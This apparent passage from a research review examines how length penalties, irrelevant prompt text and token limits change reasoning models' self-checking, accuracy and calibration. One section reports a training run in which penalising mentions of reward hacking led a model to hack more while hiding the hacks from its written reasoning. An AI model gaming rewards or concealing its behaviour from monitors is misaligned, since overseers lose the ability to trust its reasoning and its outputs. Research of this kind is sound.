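The comparison with L1 is indirect because L1's training started from DeepScaleR, whose traces were already 43% shorter than those of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in Hou and colleagues' tests. Much of L1's shortening, and perhaps much of its lost verification, may therefore have happened before training with the length reward began. L1 also adjusts its length to the budget the user sets, so it may check more or less at other budgets.

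The other two comparisons are probably cleaner. Hou and colleagues applied ThinkPrune to both the distilled model and DeepScaleR, producing two models of this size. *ConPress* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the released ThinkPrune model among those based on the distilled model, which suggests that it was trained from that model. Arora and Zanette trained distilled models directly.

Even for Arora and Zanette's model, the length penalty may not explain all of the lost verification, because traces also became shorter when they trained without the penalty. Of the three models, theirs gives the most direct comparison, and it lost the least verification beyond what uniform shortening would predict. The evidence for selective loss is therefore weaker than it appears from L1's 85%.

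However, a length penalty may remove more checks on easy questions than on olympiad problems. The calculation in the previous section suggests that the penalty discourages checking most on questions the model usually gets right. Some models also check far more on easy questions. When Li and colleagues labelled answers to 50 grade-school word problems, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode spent 56% of its tokens on verification, compared with 11% on the olympiad problems. DeepSeek-R1 spent only 8% on the grade-school problems. A length penalty could therefore remove much more checking from a model like Qwen3-32B on easy questions, which the comparison of shortened models doesn't cover.

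### What counting "wait" can and can't show

Counting words takes much less work than labelling sentences, and often shows larger drops. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, trained models with a reward based on the shortest correct answer found so far for each training question. A correct answer scores 1 if it is at most 10% longer than this record and 0.5 otherwise, while a wrong answer scores 0. The target tightens only after the model has solved the question in fewer tokens.

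After training, the model used "wait" 86% less often and "but" 79% less often. Its total use of the nine words and phrases counted, including "alternatively", "hmm" and "not sure", fell by 78.8%. Part of this drop came from shorter reasoning, since the number of steps per trace fell from 218 to 81. Per step, the model used these words and phrases about 43% less often. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%.

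Bian and colleagues conclude that the training mainly cuts unnecessary hedging and backtracking. The rise in accuracy fits this explanation, but reinforcement learning alone might have caused the rise. They leave it to future work to compare their method with the standard training method they built on, using the same amount of computation for both.

Their results do match the prediction that reasoning shortens most on easy questions. On MATH500, responses became 80% shorter for the easiest problems and 65% shorter for the hardest.

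Word counts are a poor measure of checking. They include "But x must be positive", which contains one of the nine markers but may test nothing, and miss "12 × 5 = 60, as required", which is a check with no marker. "Wait" can introduce a recheck, a change of approach or a doubt that the model never follows up. A model could also learn to write "Check: 12 × 5 = 60" instead of "Wait, let me make sure that 12 times 5 really is 60". It would then check just as often with fewer markers and fewer tokens.

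Averages can also hide attempts in which the model still reconsiders at length. Bian and colleagues sampled 512 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem and found that average length fell from 12,300 tokens to 5,500 after training. The variation they report implies a standard deviation of roughly 3,600 tokens among attempts at the same problem, both before and after training. Some attempts must therefore still have been long, and they may have contained plenty of backtracking.

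ConPress produced a similar pattern without any length reward. Deng and colleagues noticed that models write less about each question when a prompt contains more than one. Adding "1+1=?" after a question shortened the reasoning on the original question by 43% in one model and 49% in another. This suggests that the length of a model's reasoning depends partly on context, and that a model can shorten its reasoning without losing the ability to reason at length.

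Deng and colleagues used prompts with three questions to generate short traces, kept those with correct answers, and fine-tuned the same model on about 8,000 of them, with one question per example. They then counted words associated with planning, exploration, verification and reflection, such as "first", "what if", "check" and "wait". The shorter traces contained fewer words of all four kinds. Per 100 words, exploration and verification words became substantially less frequent, while the frequency of planning words hardly changed.

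They also split each trace at the point where the model first reached the correct answer. The table shows the change in token count before and after that point for a distilled 7-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Before the first correct answer | After it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −46% | −52% |
| MATH500 | −38% | −72% |
| AMC | −26% | −66% |
| AIME 2025 | −30% | −21% |

On MATH500 and AMC, another set of competition problems, most of the extra shortening was in the text after the model had found the answer. Kang and colleagues found that most reflection at this stage only confirms the answer, so many of the lost checks were probably redundant. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four problem sets, the model shortened its search for the answer more than what it wrote after finding it.

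The choice of training examples may explain why checks disappear so readily. Short, correct traces tend to contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them gets few examples of a check catching one. It could learn to skip checks even if they had been useful in the longer traces left out of the training data.

### Shorter traces that still contain reflection

A model can shorten its reasoning without reflecting less on hard questions, if the reward doesn't push for brevity everywhere. Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCompress*, trained models to write less on questions they usually got right and more on questions they usually got wrong. A wrong answer scores −1, and a correct one scores

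$$R = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{\beta z}}$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations longer the answer is than the average for that question, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. $\beta$ is the model's success rate on the question minus a running average of its success rate over all questions. When $\beta$ is 0.5, a correct answer scores 1.15 if it is two standard deviations shorter than average and 1.05 if it is two standard deviations longer. When $\beta$ is −0.5, the two scores swap, so the longer answer scores higher.

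Liang and colleagues then had GPT-4o count reflective behaviours in answers to hard questions, chosen because the untrained models had answered them incorrectly. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Reflections per answer | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 2.59 | 7,180 |
| DeepCompress | 2.64 | 5,942 |
| Length penalty on every question | 2.20 | 2,520 |
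| Length bonus on every question | 2.87 | 13,575 |

The increase from 2.59 to 2.64 reflections per answer is too small to mean much. The 3-billion-parameter model showed a clearer increase, from 2.45 to 2.73, while its answers shortened from 11,222 tokens to 4,853. A plain length penalty reduced reflections by 15% but length by 65%, so reflections per token still rose.

That seems to conflict with the ThinkARM results, in which the share of verification fell, but the difference probably comes from how Liang and colleagues counted. They asked GPT-4o to look for "beneficial" behaviours, including verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working through cases, so a rise in the total could come from better planning. An average of two or three per answer is also very low for traces of this length. Lee and colleagues counted about 25 checks per trace. GPT-4o may have listed each kind of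 behaviour once, with an example, and a count like that would barely change if a model went from 20 checks to five. DeepCompress therefore shows that a shortened model can still reflect in several ways, but not how often it checks.

Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a stricter count in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*. They searched for 13 patterns of explicit self-correction, such as "I made a mistake", and left out vaguer words such as "hmm" and "actually". They tested these patterns by reading more than 400 traces.

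Woodward and colleagues trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on physics problems using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example traces, here written by a larger Qwen model. Neither method made traces shorter, so the study doesn't test a length penalty, but it shows how backtracking can change for other reasons. The table covers 100 attempts at each of 80 problems.

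| | Original model | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per trace | 7,148 | 7,136 | 8,361 |
| Self-corrections per trace | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| In correct attempts | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| In wrong attempts | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

Reinforcement learning barely changed the total amount of backtracking, but more of it happened in successful attempts. Woodward and colleagues suggest that the model learned to use self-correction on problems it can solve and less often in futile loops.

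A simpler explanation for much of this shift could be a change in which problems the model solves. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 39% to 54%, so the correct attempts now include some problems the model used to get wrong, which are probably harder and take more backtracking. If the newly correct attempts contained as many self-corrections as the original model's failed attempts did on average, the figure for correct attempts would rise from 12.9 to about 18 without any change in how the model reasons. That rise is about two thirds of the observed increase.

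Supervised fine-tuning reduced backtracking in both correct and wrong attempts, even though traces became 17% longer and accuracy rose to 58%. The trained model may have made fewer mistakes to correct. It may also have worded its corrections in ways the 13 patterns miss, because it was imitating another model's prose. Written self-correction can therefore drop without pressure to be brief, even as performance improves.

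### Checks that the model never writes down

Researchers can count only the checks that appear in a trace, but a language model does a lot of computation before it writes each token, and some of that computation could test a result. A model that shortens its traces might check silently, as Qwen seemed to do on Countdown. It could reject a bad step before writing it or check a result as part of the next calculation.

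A model can do only a limited amount of checking without writing it down, because it has a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token and long calculations usually depend on written intermediate results. It can plausibly confirm 12 × 5 = 60 without writing anything, but probably can't redo a page of algebra that way. So when a short recheck disappears from the text, that is weaker evidence that the model checks less than when a second full derivation disappears.

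A written check may also have no effect on the answer. A model can produce "let me make sure" and "yes, that works" as stock phrases when its answer is already fixed. Removing these phrases would shorten the trace without changing the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) addresses the broader question of whether written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer. Woodward and colleagues present their backtracking counts as trends in the text, not as direct measurements of what the model computes.

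Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Reward hacking means earning reward through a shortcut that the designers didn't intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the task.

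During this run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grading system, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

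Hacking probably increased, so anyone relying on the word count would have wrongly concluded that it had fallen by more than half. The word count also exaggerated how much less open the model became about its hacks. The share of hacks it mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6% by the end of training, a much smaller drop than the word count's 61%.

Self-checking could likewise continue without appearing in the written reasoning, but the comparison has limits. Google's penalty discouraged a particular topic, while a length penalty discourages all text equally. A model can also easily hack without writing about it, because it only has to leave out the explanation, whereas many checks work only if the model writes out the steps.

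Silent checks are also harder to detect than unmentioned hacks. Google could find the hacks by examining the finished solutions, but a correct answer looks the same whether or not the model checked it. Researchers could look for silent checking by inserting an error partway through a trace and letting the model continue. A model that no longer checks would build on the error, while one that checks silently should sometimes recover without mentioning the error.

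## What happens to accuracy when a model checks less?

A reasoning trace can get shorter because training changed the model, because other text in the prompt leads the model to write less, or because a length limit cuts the trace off. Only training changes the model itself, so only training could remove its ability to check its work. When a prompt or a limit lowers accuracy, the model still has that ability but doesn't use it or has no room to.

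### Small losses, then a collapse

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, trained two distilled models with a reward meant to compress easy questions and leave hard ones alone. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct answer of $L$ tokens scores

$$R = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{L}}$$

With $\alpha$ at 4, shortening a correct answer from 400 tokens to 100 raises its score from 1.2 to 1.4, while shortening one from 10,000 to 9,700 barely changes the score. The training used only GSM8K's grade-school problems. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with average token counts in brackets.

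| Setting | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.6% (1,629) | 92.4% (4,141) | 54.7% (12,816) |
| $\alpha$ = 4 | 90.1% (218) | 91.3% (1,906) | 55.7% (9,056) |
| $\alpha$ = 8 | 91.9% (139) | 88.5% (1,362) | 50.7% (9,618) |
| $\alpha$ = 10 | 87.6% (133) | 78.9% (816) | 42.3% (7,242) |

With $\alpha$ at 4, the model used less than half as many tokens as the original on MATH500, and its accuracy was about a point lower. With $\alpha$ at 10, accuracy fell on all three tests, and the model made nearly three times as many errors as the original on MATH500.

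Ling and colleagues describe this kind of collapse as a weakness of competing rewards that subtract a penalty from 1, which can lower a long correct answer's score towards that of a wrong one. Their reward adds a bonus instead, but a large bonus has a similar effect. With $\alpha$ at 10, a correct answer scores 2 at 100 tokens and 1.5 at 400, so a model that answers in 100 tokens gets the same average score even if it is right only three quarters as often.

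Average length doesn't predict exactly where accuracy will collapse. Between the two strongest settings, GSM8K answers shortened by only six tokens, yet accuracy fell by 4.3 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy declined more gradually. Its best published scores come from different values of $\alpha$, and with the value that did best on GSM8K and AIME 2024, it scored 81.9% on MATH500, a point below the original model.

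After training, only 26 of 1,319 GSM8K responses still had a separate thinking section, compared with 162 of 500 on MATH500 and all 30 on AIME 2024. The model could still reason in writing without that section. In one example, it put two short calculations directly in its answer, using 54 tokens where the original model had used 265. It dropped the section mainly on easy questions, which looks more like a change of habit than a lost ability.

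A similar threshold appears outside mathematics. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trained a decision-making model with a length penalty that applied only beyond a set token budget. A budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning and lowered accuracy on a test of paired decisions from about 60% to 52.9%. With budgets of 2,048 and 3,072 tokens, accuracy was 59.2% and 59.9%.

When a model's answers contain little redundant text, less can be cut before accuracy falls. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) applied a plain length penalty to a 1-billion-parameter model whose GSM8K answers averaged only 78 tokens. After 50 training steps, they averaged 29 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The original answers had little room for rechecking, so the training probably removed steps of the solution itself.

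### Which questions suffer most?

Length penalties usually reduce accuracy most on hard tests. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning with and without the length reward from Kimi k1.5. The last column gives the relative increase in wrong answers.

| Test | Tokens without / with length reward | Accuracy without / with length reward | Increase in errors |
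|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 915 / 437 | 96.1% / 93.3% | 69% |
| MATH500 | 2,533 / 1,008 | 93.6% / 88.6% | 78% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,636 / 4,444 | 61.9% / 43.8% | 48% |
| AIME 2025 | 9,087 / 5,867 | 50.5% / 37.3% | 27% |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9,427 / 5,394 | 31.7% / 20.5% | 16% |

The model's accuracy fell by 18 points on AIME 2024 and by under 3 on GSM8K, but the relative increase in errors was larger on the two easy tests, including GSM8K. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that reflection corrects the largest share of first-answer errors on easy problems. A user who asks easy questions would notice few extra mistakes, even though the number of mistakes would rise by well over half.

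Wang and colleagues also found that shorter attempts at the same question were more likely to be correct early in training, but this advantage faded as the length penalty continued to shorten the answers. The penalty seems to remove mostly waste at first and then more and more useful reasoning, which would explain why the first cuts reduce accuracy less than later ones.

Thinking less may lower accuracy only slightly on the hardest questions, because models rarely solve them anyway. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) grouped questions by how often Qwen3 models solved them. The length of an attempt made little difference to accuracy on questions the models solved more than 75% of the time or no more than 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when an attempt was about as long as the average correct one. This would explain why Qwen3-4B lost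 fewer points on HMMT, where it solved under a third of the problems, than on AIME 2024.

When He and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty on output length, its accuracy rose on many questions it had previously solved between a quarter and half of the time. Part of this gain may be due to chance, because a model that happened to do badly on a question when first measured will tend to do better the next time even if nothing has changed.

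*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared models trained with different length penalties and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens when trained without a length penalty. But on AIME 2025, the hardest test, the accuracy of both Qwen3 models kept rising with length, in one case from 13.3% to 21.5%.

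Even where accuracy peaked early, the model's most common answer to each question kept getting more accurate as responses got longer. Individual attempts also differed from that answer more often, which cancelled the gain. A moderate length penalty can therefore raise average accuracy by making a model more consistent, even though its most common answer would have been right on more questions with longer reasoning.

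### Tasks unlike the training data

Models trained to be brief on one kind of problem are also briefer on others, but the effect on accuracy varies. *LACONIC* (2026) trained models to be brief on mathematics, then tested them on science, law-school admission and general-knowledge questions. These models used 44% fewer tokens than models trained without length control and were about as accurate on average.

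In *Selective Latent Thinking*, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM-Hard, which was unlike its training data, fell by nearly half, from 15.3% to 8.1%. On two sets of simple word problems that overlapped with its training data, the model lost at most about a sixth of its accuracy. GSM-Hard is also harder, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from unfamiliarity.

A model can also stay accurate but get worse in other ways. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* that shortening a model's reasoning often weakened its safety, resistance to hallucination or reliability across languages.

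### Has the trained model lost the ability?

If training only teaches a model to stop early, raising its token limit and making it continue should restore its accuracy. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models trained under a fixed token limit. The reward worked like ThinkPrune's, with no penalty for length within the limit. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 before and after training with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

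| Token limit during the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

A developer who tested the model only with a limit of 8,000 tokens would see a gain of 41 points. With a limit of 64,000, the trained model scored 22 points below the original because it barely used the extra tokens. Across repeated runs, its answers averaged about 6,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 before training. The loss at 64,000 tokens was much smaller on other tasks, at 2.2 points on GPQA and 1.0 point on LiveCodeBench.

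Training on hard problems seems to cause much of the loss in accuracy, because the original model often hits the token limit on them and scores 0. When Zavidnyi and colleagues trained on the easier GSM8K problems instead, the loss on AIME at 64,000 tokens shrank from 22.3 points to 6.8. Training a model to imitate traces that the researchers had cut short also stopped it from benefiting from extra tokens, but a model trained on naturally short traces still benefited.

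They then deleted the final answer of a version trained with a 4,000-token limit, added "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. The model wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens. Accuracy did not change on AIME, and rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. The researchers conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself, not just taught the model to stop early.

This is some evidence that the training did more than change a habit, but it doesn't show that the model lost the ability to check. The model stopped soon after each "Wait", so its traces never came close to their original length. Adding "Wait" also fails on models that weren't trained to be brief. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forcing ordinary distilled models to continue lengthened their reasoning from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000, while accuracy steadily fell. The extra text often replaced useful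 work instead of building on it.

Another way to test whether a model has lost an ability is to sample many attempts at a question and see whether any succeeds. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) found that models whose training preserved exploration of different approaches on hard questions did better on this measure than models rewarded only for brevity. Rewarding brevity alone may therefore reduce the range of questions a model can solve, even with many attempts.

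*Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) concludes that its method, LC-R1, did not reduce exploration. When Wang and colleagues applied LC-R1 to Qwen3-4B, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 61.9% to 41.4%. These results come from different models, but both could be true if a model can still find the right solution but does so less often.

Feron's spelling test is the clearest sign that the penalised model skips checks out of habit, since it went back to checking each word when told to work step by step. Very long training may do more damage. He et al. found that under a length penalty, Qwen3-4B's answers shortened at first and then grew again, mainly because its wrong answers became longer. They suspect the model was losing its ability to complete a valid solution.

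### Irrelevant text can suppress checking

Changing the prompt is a cleaner test of habit because the model stays the same. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, after an unrelated problem in the same conversation, and alongside a second problem in the same prompt.

The table shows what the Shakespeare text did to performance on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

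| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |

The largest cut in tokens was 74%, when Gemini 3 Flash answered GPQA questions after an unrelated problem. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. After the Shakespeare text, gpt-oss-120b used 66% fewer tokens on GPQA, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. So the size of the cut is a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls, at least across models.

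To see which problems were affected, Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each with two of the models. Accuracy dropped mainly on problems of medium and high difficulty.

They also found where the first candidate answer appeared in reasoning traces on MATH-500. In Qwen3-32B, the part before this answer shrank by 12.4% and the part after it by 36.1%. The difference was larger in the other two models they examined. In Gemma 4 31B, the part before the first answer stayed almost as long, while the part after it shrank by more than half.

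To rule out the possibility that the models checked less because their reasoning happened to go more smoothly, the researchers took Qwen3-32B's nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write that stretch again with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The reasoning before the cut was identical in each case.

| Irrelevant tokens in the prompt | Reasoning ended | New text contained "wait" | New text contained "but" |
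|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 11% | 46% |
| 128 | 26% | 10% | 38% |
| 16,000 | 46% | 5% | 20% |

Given the same work, the model was more than twice as likely to stop when the prompt contained 16,000 irrelevant tokens. It checked more when that text was removed, so it evidently could still do so.

The irrelevant text also made the model more confident. Rodionov and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-32B near the end of its reasoning and asked how likely its answer was to be right. With traces it had written without any extra text, it chose the highest category, "almost certain", in 62.0% of cases, compared with 90.4% when the researchers put 16,000 irrelevant tokens before the same traces. The reasoning was identical, so the extra confidence can't have come from better evidence.

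The size of this effect depends on how the researchers asked about confidence. When they requested a number from 0 to 99 instead, the share of top scores rose only from 85.9% to 90.4%. They didn't test whether the higher confidence was less accurate. The rise in confidence may help explain why the model stopped sooner, since a more confident model has less reason to check.

### Does restoring the checks restore accuracy?

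If missing checks caused the lower accuracy, adding them back should restore accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues took traces the model had written after the Shakespeare text, added "Wait, let's check everything again", and let the model continue with or without that text in its prompt.

| Model | After Shakespeare | Extra check, text kept | Extra check, text removed | Problem alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
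| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Gemma recovered most of its lost accuracy, but only when the researchers also removed the irrelevant text. Qwen3.5-27B recovered less than a quarter of its lost accuracy, whether or not the text was removed. Irrelevant text seems to make checks less effective as well as rarer, and a late check can't always correct an earlier mistake. With 400 problems, one percentage point is only four answers, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

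Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on long reasoning traces, with irrelevant text added to many of the prompts. Before this training, adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare to the prompt cut the model's reasoning on MATH-500 by 29% and its accuracy by 3.1 points. Afterwards, the same text hardly shortened its reasoning, from an average of 2,869 tokens to 2,806, but accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%.

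Most of the accuracy loss remained after the reasoning had returned to nearly full length. At least in this model, irrelevant text probably interferes with the reasoning directly, so missing checks don't explain the whole loss. Asking for maximum effort didn't solve the problem, since irrelevant text still shortened the reasoning by a similar proportion.

### Limits that cut the model off

An imposed token limit can lower accuracy even if the reasoning so far is sound, because the model may not have stated an answer yet. The original Qwen3.5-4B reached a 4,000-token limit on 96% of GPQA questions. When Zavidnyi and colleagues closed its reasoning at that point and asked for an answer, accuracy rose by 56.2 points. The same step added only 8.9 points on AIME, presumably because the model had rarely worked out the answer by then.

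*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) limited four models to between 10% and 70% of the tokens they normally used. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of AIME problems, compared with 53% when told to answer without reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash scored 67% without reasoning and 17% with a tenth of its usual tokens. At that limit, Grok 4.1 still scored 83%, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored zero.

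Su and colleagues suggest that unfinished reasoning leads a model to wrong answers. That may happen, but an attempt that never reached an answer would also count as wrong, and direct answers are much less likely to hit the length limit. The results show that cutting off a long trace can produce lower accuracy than asking for a direct answer, but they are weak evidence about checking, because a model stopped halfway may not have produced anything to check yet.

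*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) looked more directly at correction. After small models answered multiple-choice questions, a user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could write a reply before giving a final answer. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on 1,000 general-knowledge questions.

| | Reply of up to 96 tokens | Reply of up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 12.3% | 43.2% |
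| Right answers abandoned | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −1.3 | +5.7 |

The model could correct far more of its errors than the short replies suggested. Longer replies also led it to abandon more right answers, but the corrections outweighed them. If a share $a$ of the first answers is right, and the model corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $k$ of its right ones, accuracy changes by

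$$\Delta = (1 - a)c - ak$$

Qwen3-4B started with 66% of its answers right, so with long replies it gained about 14.7 points by correcting wrong answers and lost 9.0 by abandoning right ones. If it had started above 76%, the same rates of correcting and abandoning answers would have lowered its accuracy. Checking can therefore do harm when most answers are already right, unless the model rarely abandons a right one.

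The rise from 12.3% to 43.2% probably overstates the value of checking. Lee switched off Qwen3's thinking mode and took its first answer without any written reasoning, so a long reply was the model's first chance to work through the question. Reasoning before answering would have prevented some of the same errors. The short limit also cut off many replies, so the result doesn't show how well a model would check if it had learned to do so in 96 tokens.

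### Does shorter reasoning get there sooner?

A model that finishes in fewer tokens may reason more efficiently, or it may only commit to an answer earlier. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tried to tell these apart by comparing answers after the same amount of reasoning. They used gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained to work at low, medium or high effort.

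For each question, researchers cut the high-effort trace to the length of a low- or medium-effort trace and compared the answers the model favoured at that point. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. But when traces were cut at a fixed 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from questions where only the lower-effort trace had finished. Where both were unfinished, the differences were small and did not consistently favour either effort level.

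Low effort therefore seems to help mainly by making the model commit to an answer sooner. High effort could still be more accurate if the model had time to finish. The same model can run at either effort level, so choosing low effort leaves some of its ability unused but doesn't remove it.

An instruction to be brief can improve the reasoning itself, at least slightly. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritise an early answer, its accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points even on questions that the model had not finished either with or without the instruction. By 2,048 tokens, the instruction made no clear difference.

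Longer reasoning corrected only some wrong answers. The researchers stopped Qwen3-14B at points where it favoured a wrong answer. When made to answer immediately, it gave the right answer in 20% to 30% of cases, depending on the test and cutoff. When allowed to reason for much longer, it gave the right answer in 27% to 38% of cases and ended up with the same wrong answer in 36% to 56%.

When the gpt-oss models finished early at lower effort, they were right more often than when their high-effort traces were cut at the same length. But when they were wrong, they had often given the correct option almost no probability. That probability was below one in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of the completed lower-effort traces, compared with no more than 12% of the cut high-effort traces.

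## Are the remaining errors stated with more confidence?

Carlon and colleagues' results suggest that a model that finishes sooner can be more confident in its wrong answers, but they compared effort settings of the same model. A direct test would compare a model's stated confidence in its wrong answers before and after training with a length penalty. No published study appears to have done this.

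Most evaluations of models trained to think less report only accuracy and token savings. Zeng and colleagues also tested safety, hallucination and performance across languages, but not calibration. Feron found no clear change in confident false claims in a comparison on 100 chat requests, though a test that small could easily miss one.

### The nearest direct evidence

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* comes closest to answering this question, because it compares models trained with length penalties of different strengths. It measures how often a model's attempts at the same question agree, which researchers often use as a substitute for asking the model how confident it is. The paper calls the share of attempts that differ from the most common answer "mode leakage". If 7 out of 10 attempts give the same answer, mode leakage is 30%.

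For Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, models trained to write less agreed with themselves more across repeated attempts, but their most common answer was right less often. Someone who judged reliability by agreement would therefore trust these models more, even though they were less accurate. In the other three settings that the paper shows in detail, agreement and accuracy were both lower for the models with the shortest answers than for those with medium-length answers.

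Reasoning can also improve the calibration of one confidence measure while worsening that of another. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models on questions about images, with and without written reasoning. For Gemma3-4B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, reasoning raised the ECE of a measure based on token probabilities from 0.397 to 0.513 but lowered the ECE of agreement from 0.521 to 0.268. A length penalty could likewise improve one measure and harm another, so neither can be used in place of the confidence percentage a user reads.

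### Taking the alternatives out of a trace

The best evidence for the worry comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), in which Yoon, Kim and colleagues asked models to place their confidence in one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons.

Greater accuracy doesn't explain all of this. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct both got about 72% right, but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.129, respectively. The ordinary model gave more than 80% of its answers a confidence of about 85% or 95%.

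To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and had the model answer again from them. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed or reworded hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, it removed alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. The table shows accuracy, ECE (lower is better) and AUROC (higher is better). NonambigQA is a second set of factual questions.

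| Trace | TriviaQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% / 0.042 / 0.782 | 49.1% / 0.195 / 0.749 |
| Without explicit reasoning about confidence | 72.2% / 0.063 / 0.763 | 49.4% / 0.187 / 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 72.6% / 0.109 / 0.837 | 50.0% / 0.262 / 0.784 |
| Without alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% / 0.161 / 0.734 | 50.0% / 0.341 / 0.728 |
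| No reasoning | 69.7% / 0.150 / 0.689 | 45.7% / 0.359 / 0.618 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration the most and hardly changed accuracy. If overconfidence accounts for all of the expected calibration error (ECE), the model's average confidence on TriviaQA rose from about 77% to 89%. After the removal, its ECE was about as high as with no reasoning.

However, the editing deleted the evidence against the answer and kept the evidence for it, which would make any argument more convincing. A length penalty might also remove redundant support for the answer, and a retrained model would be working from a trace it wrote itself. The experiment shows what could happen if training mainly removed the doubts.

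Two other results suggest that the written reasoning itself improves calibration. Yoon and colleagues asked reasoning models for an answer and a confidence level at 11 evenly spaced points, from before the reasoning began to its end. Calibration generally improved as the reasoning went on, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. They also gave non-reasoning models three examples of long, exploratory reasoning in the prompt. Without further training, this lowered GLM-4-32B's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029.

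But adding "Wait" to the end of a finished trace to make the model continue didn't reliably help. A length penalty that removed only the last few rechecks might therefore do little harm to calibration.

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports a similar benefit from long reasoning on tasks with more than one correct solution. As the tasks became more complex, models using short reasoning found a smaller share of the solutions but stayed just as confident, while models using long reasoning became less confident. These tasks favour long reasoning by design, since a model that stops at its first solution misses the others.

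### When longer reasoning makes errors sound surer

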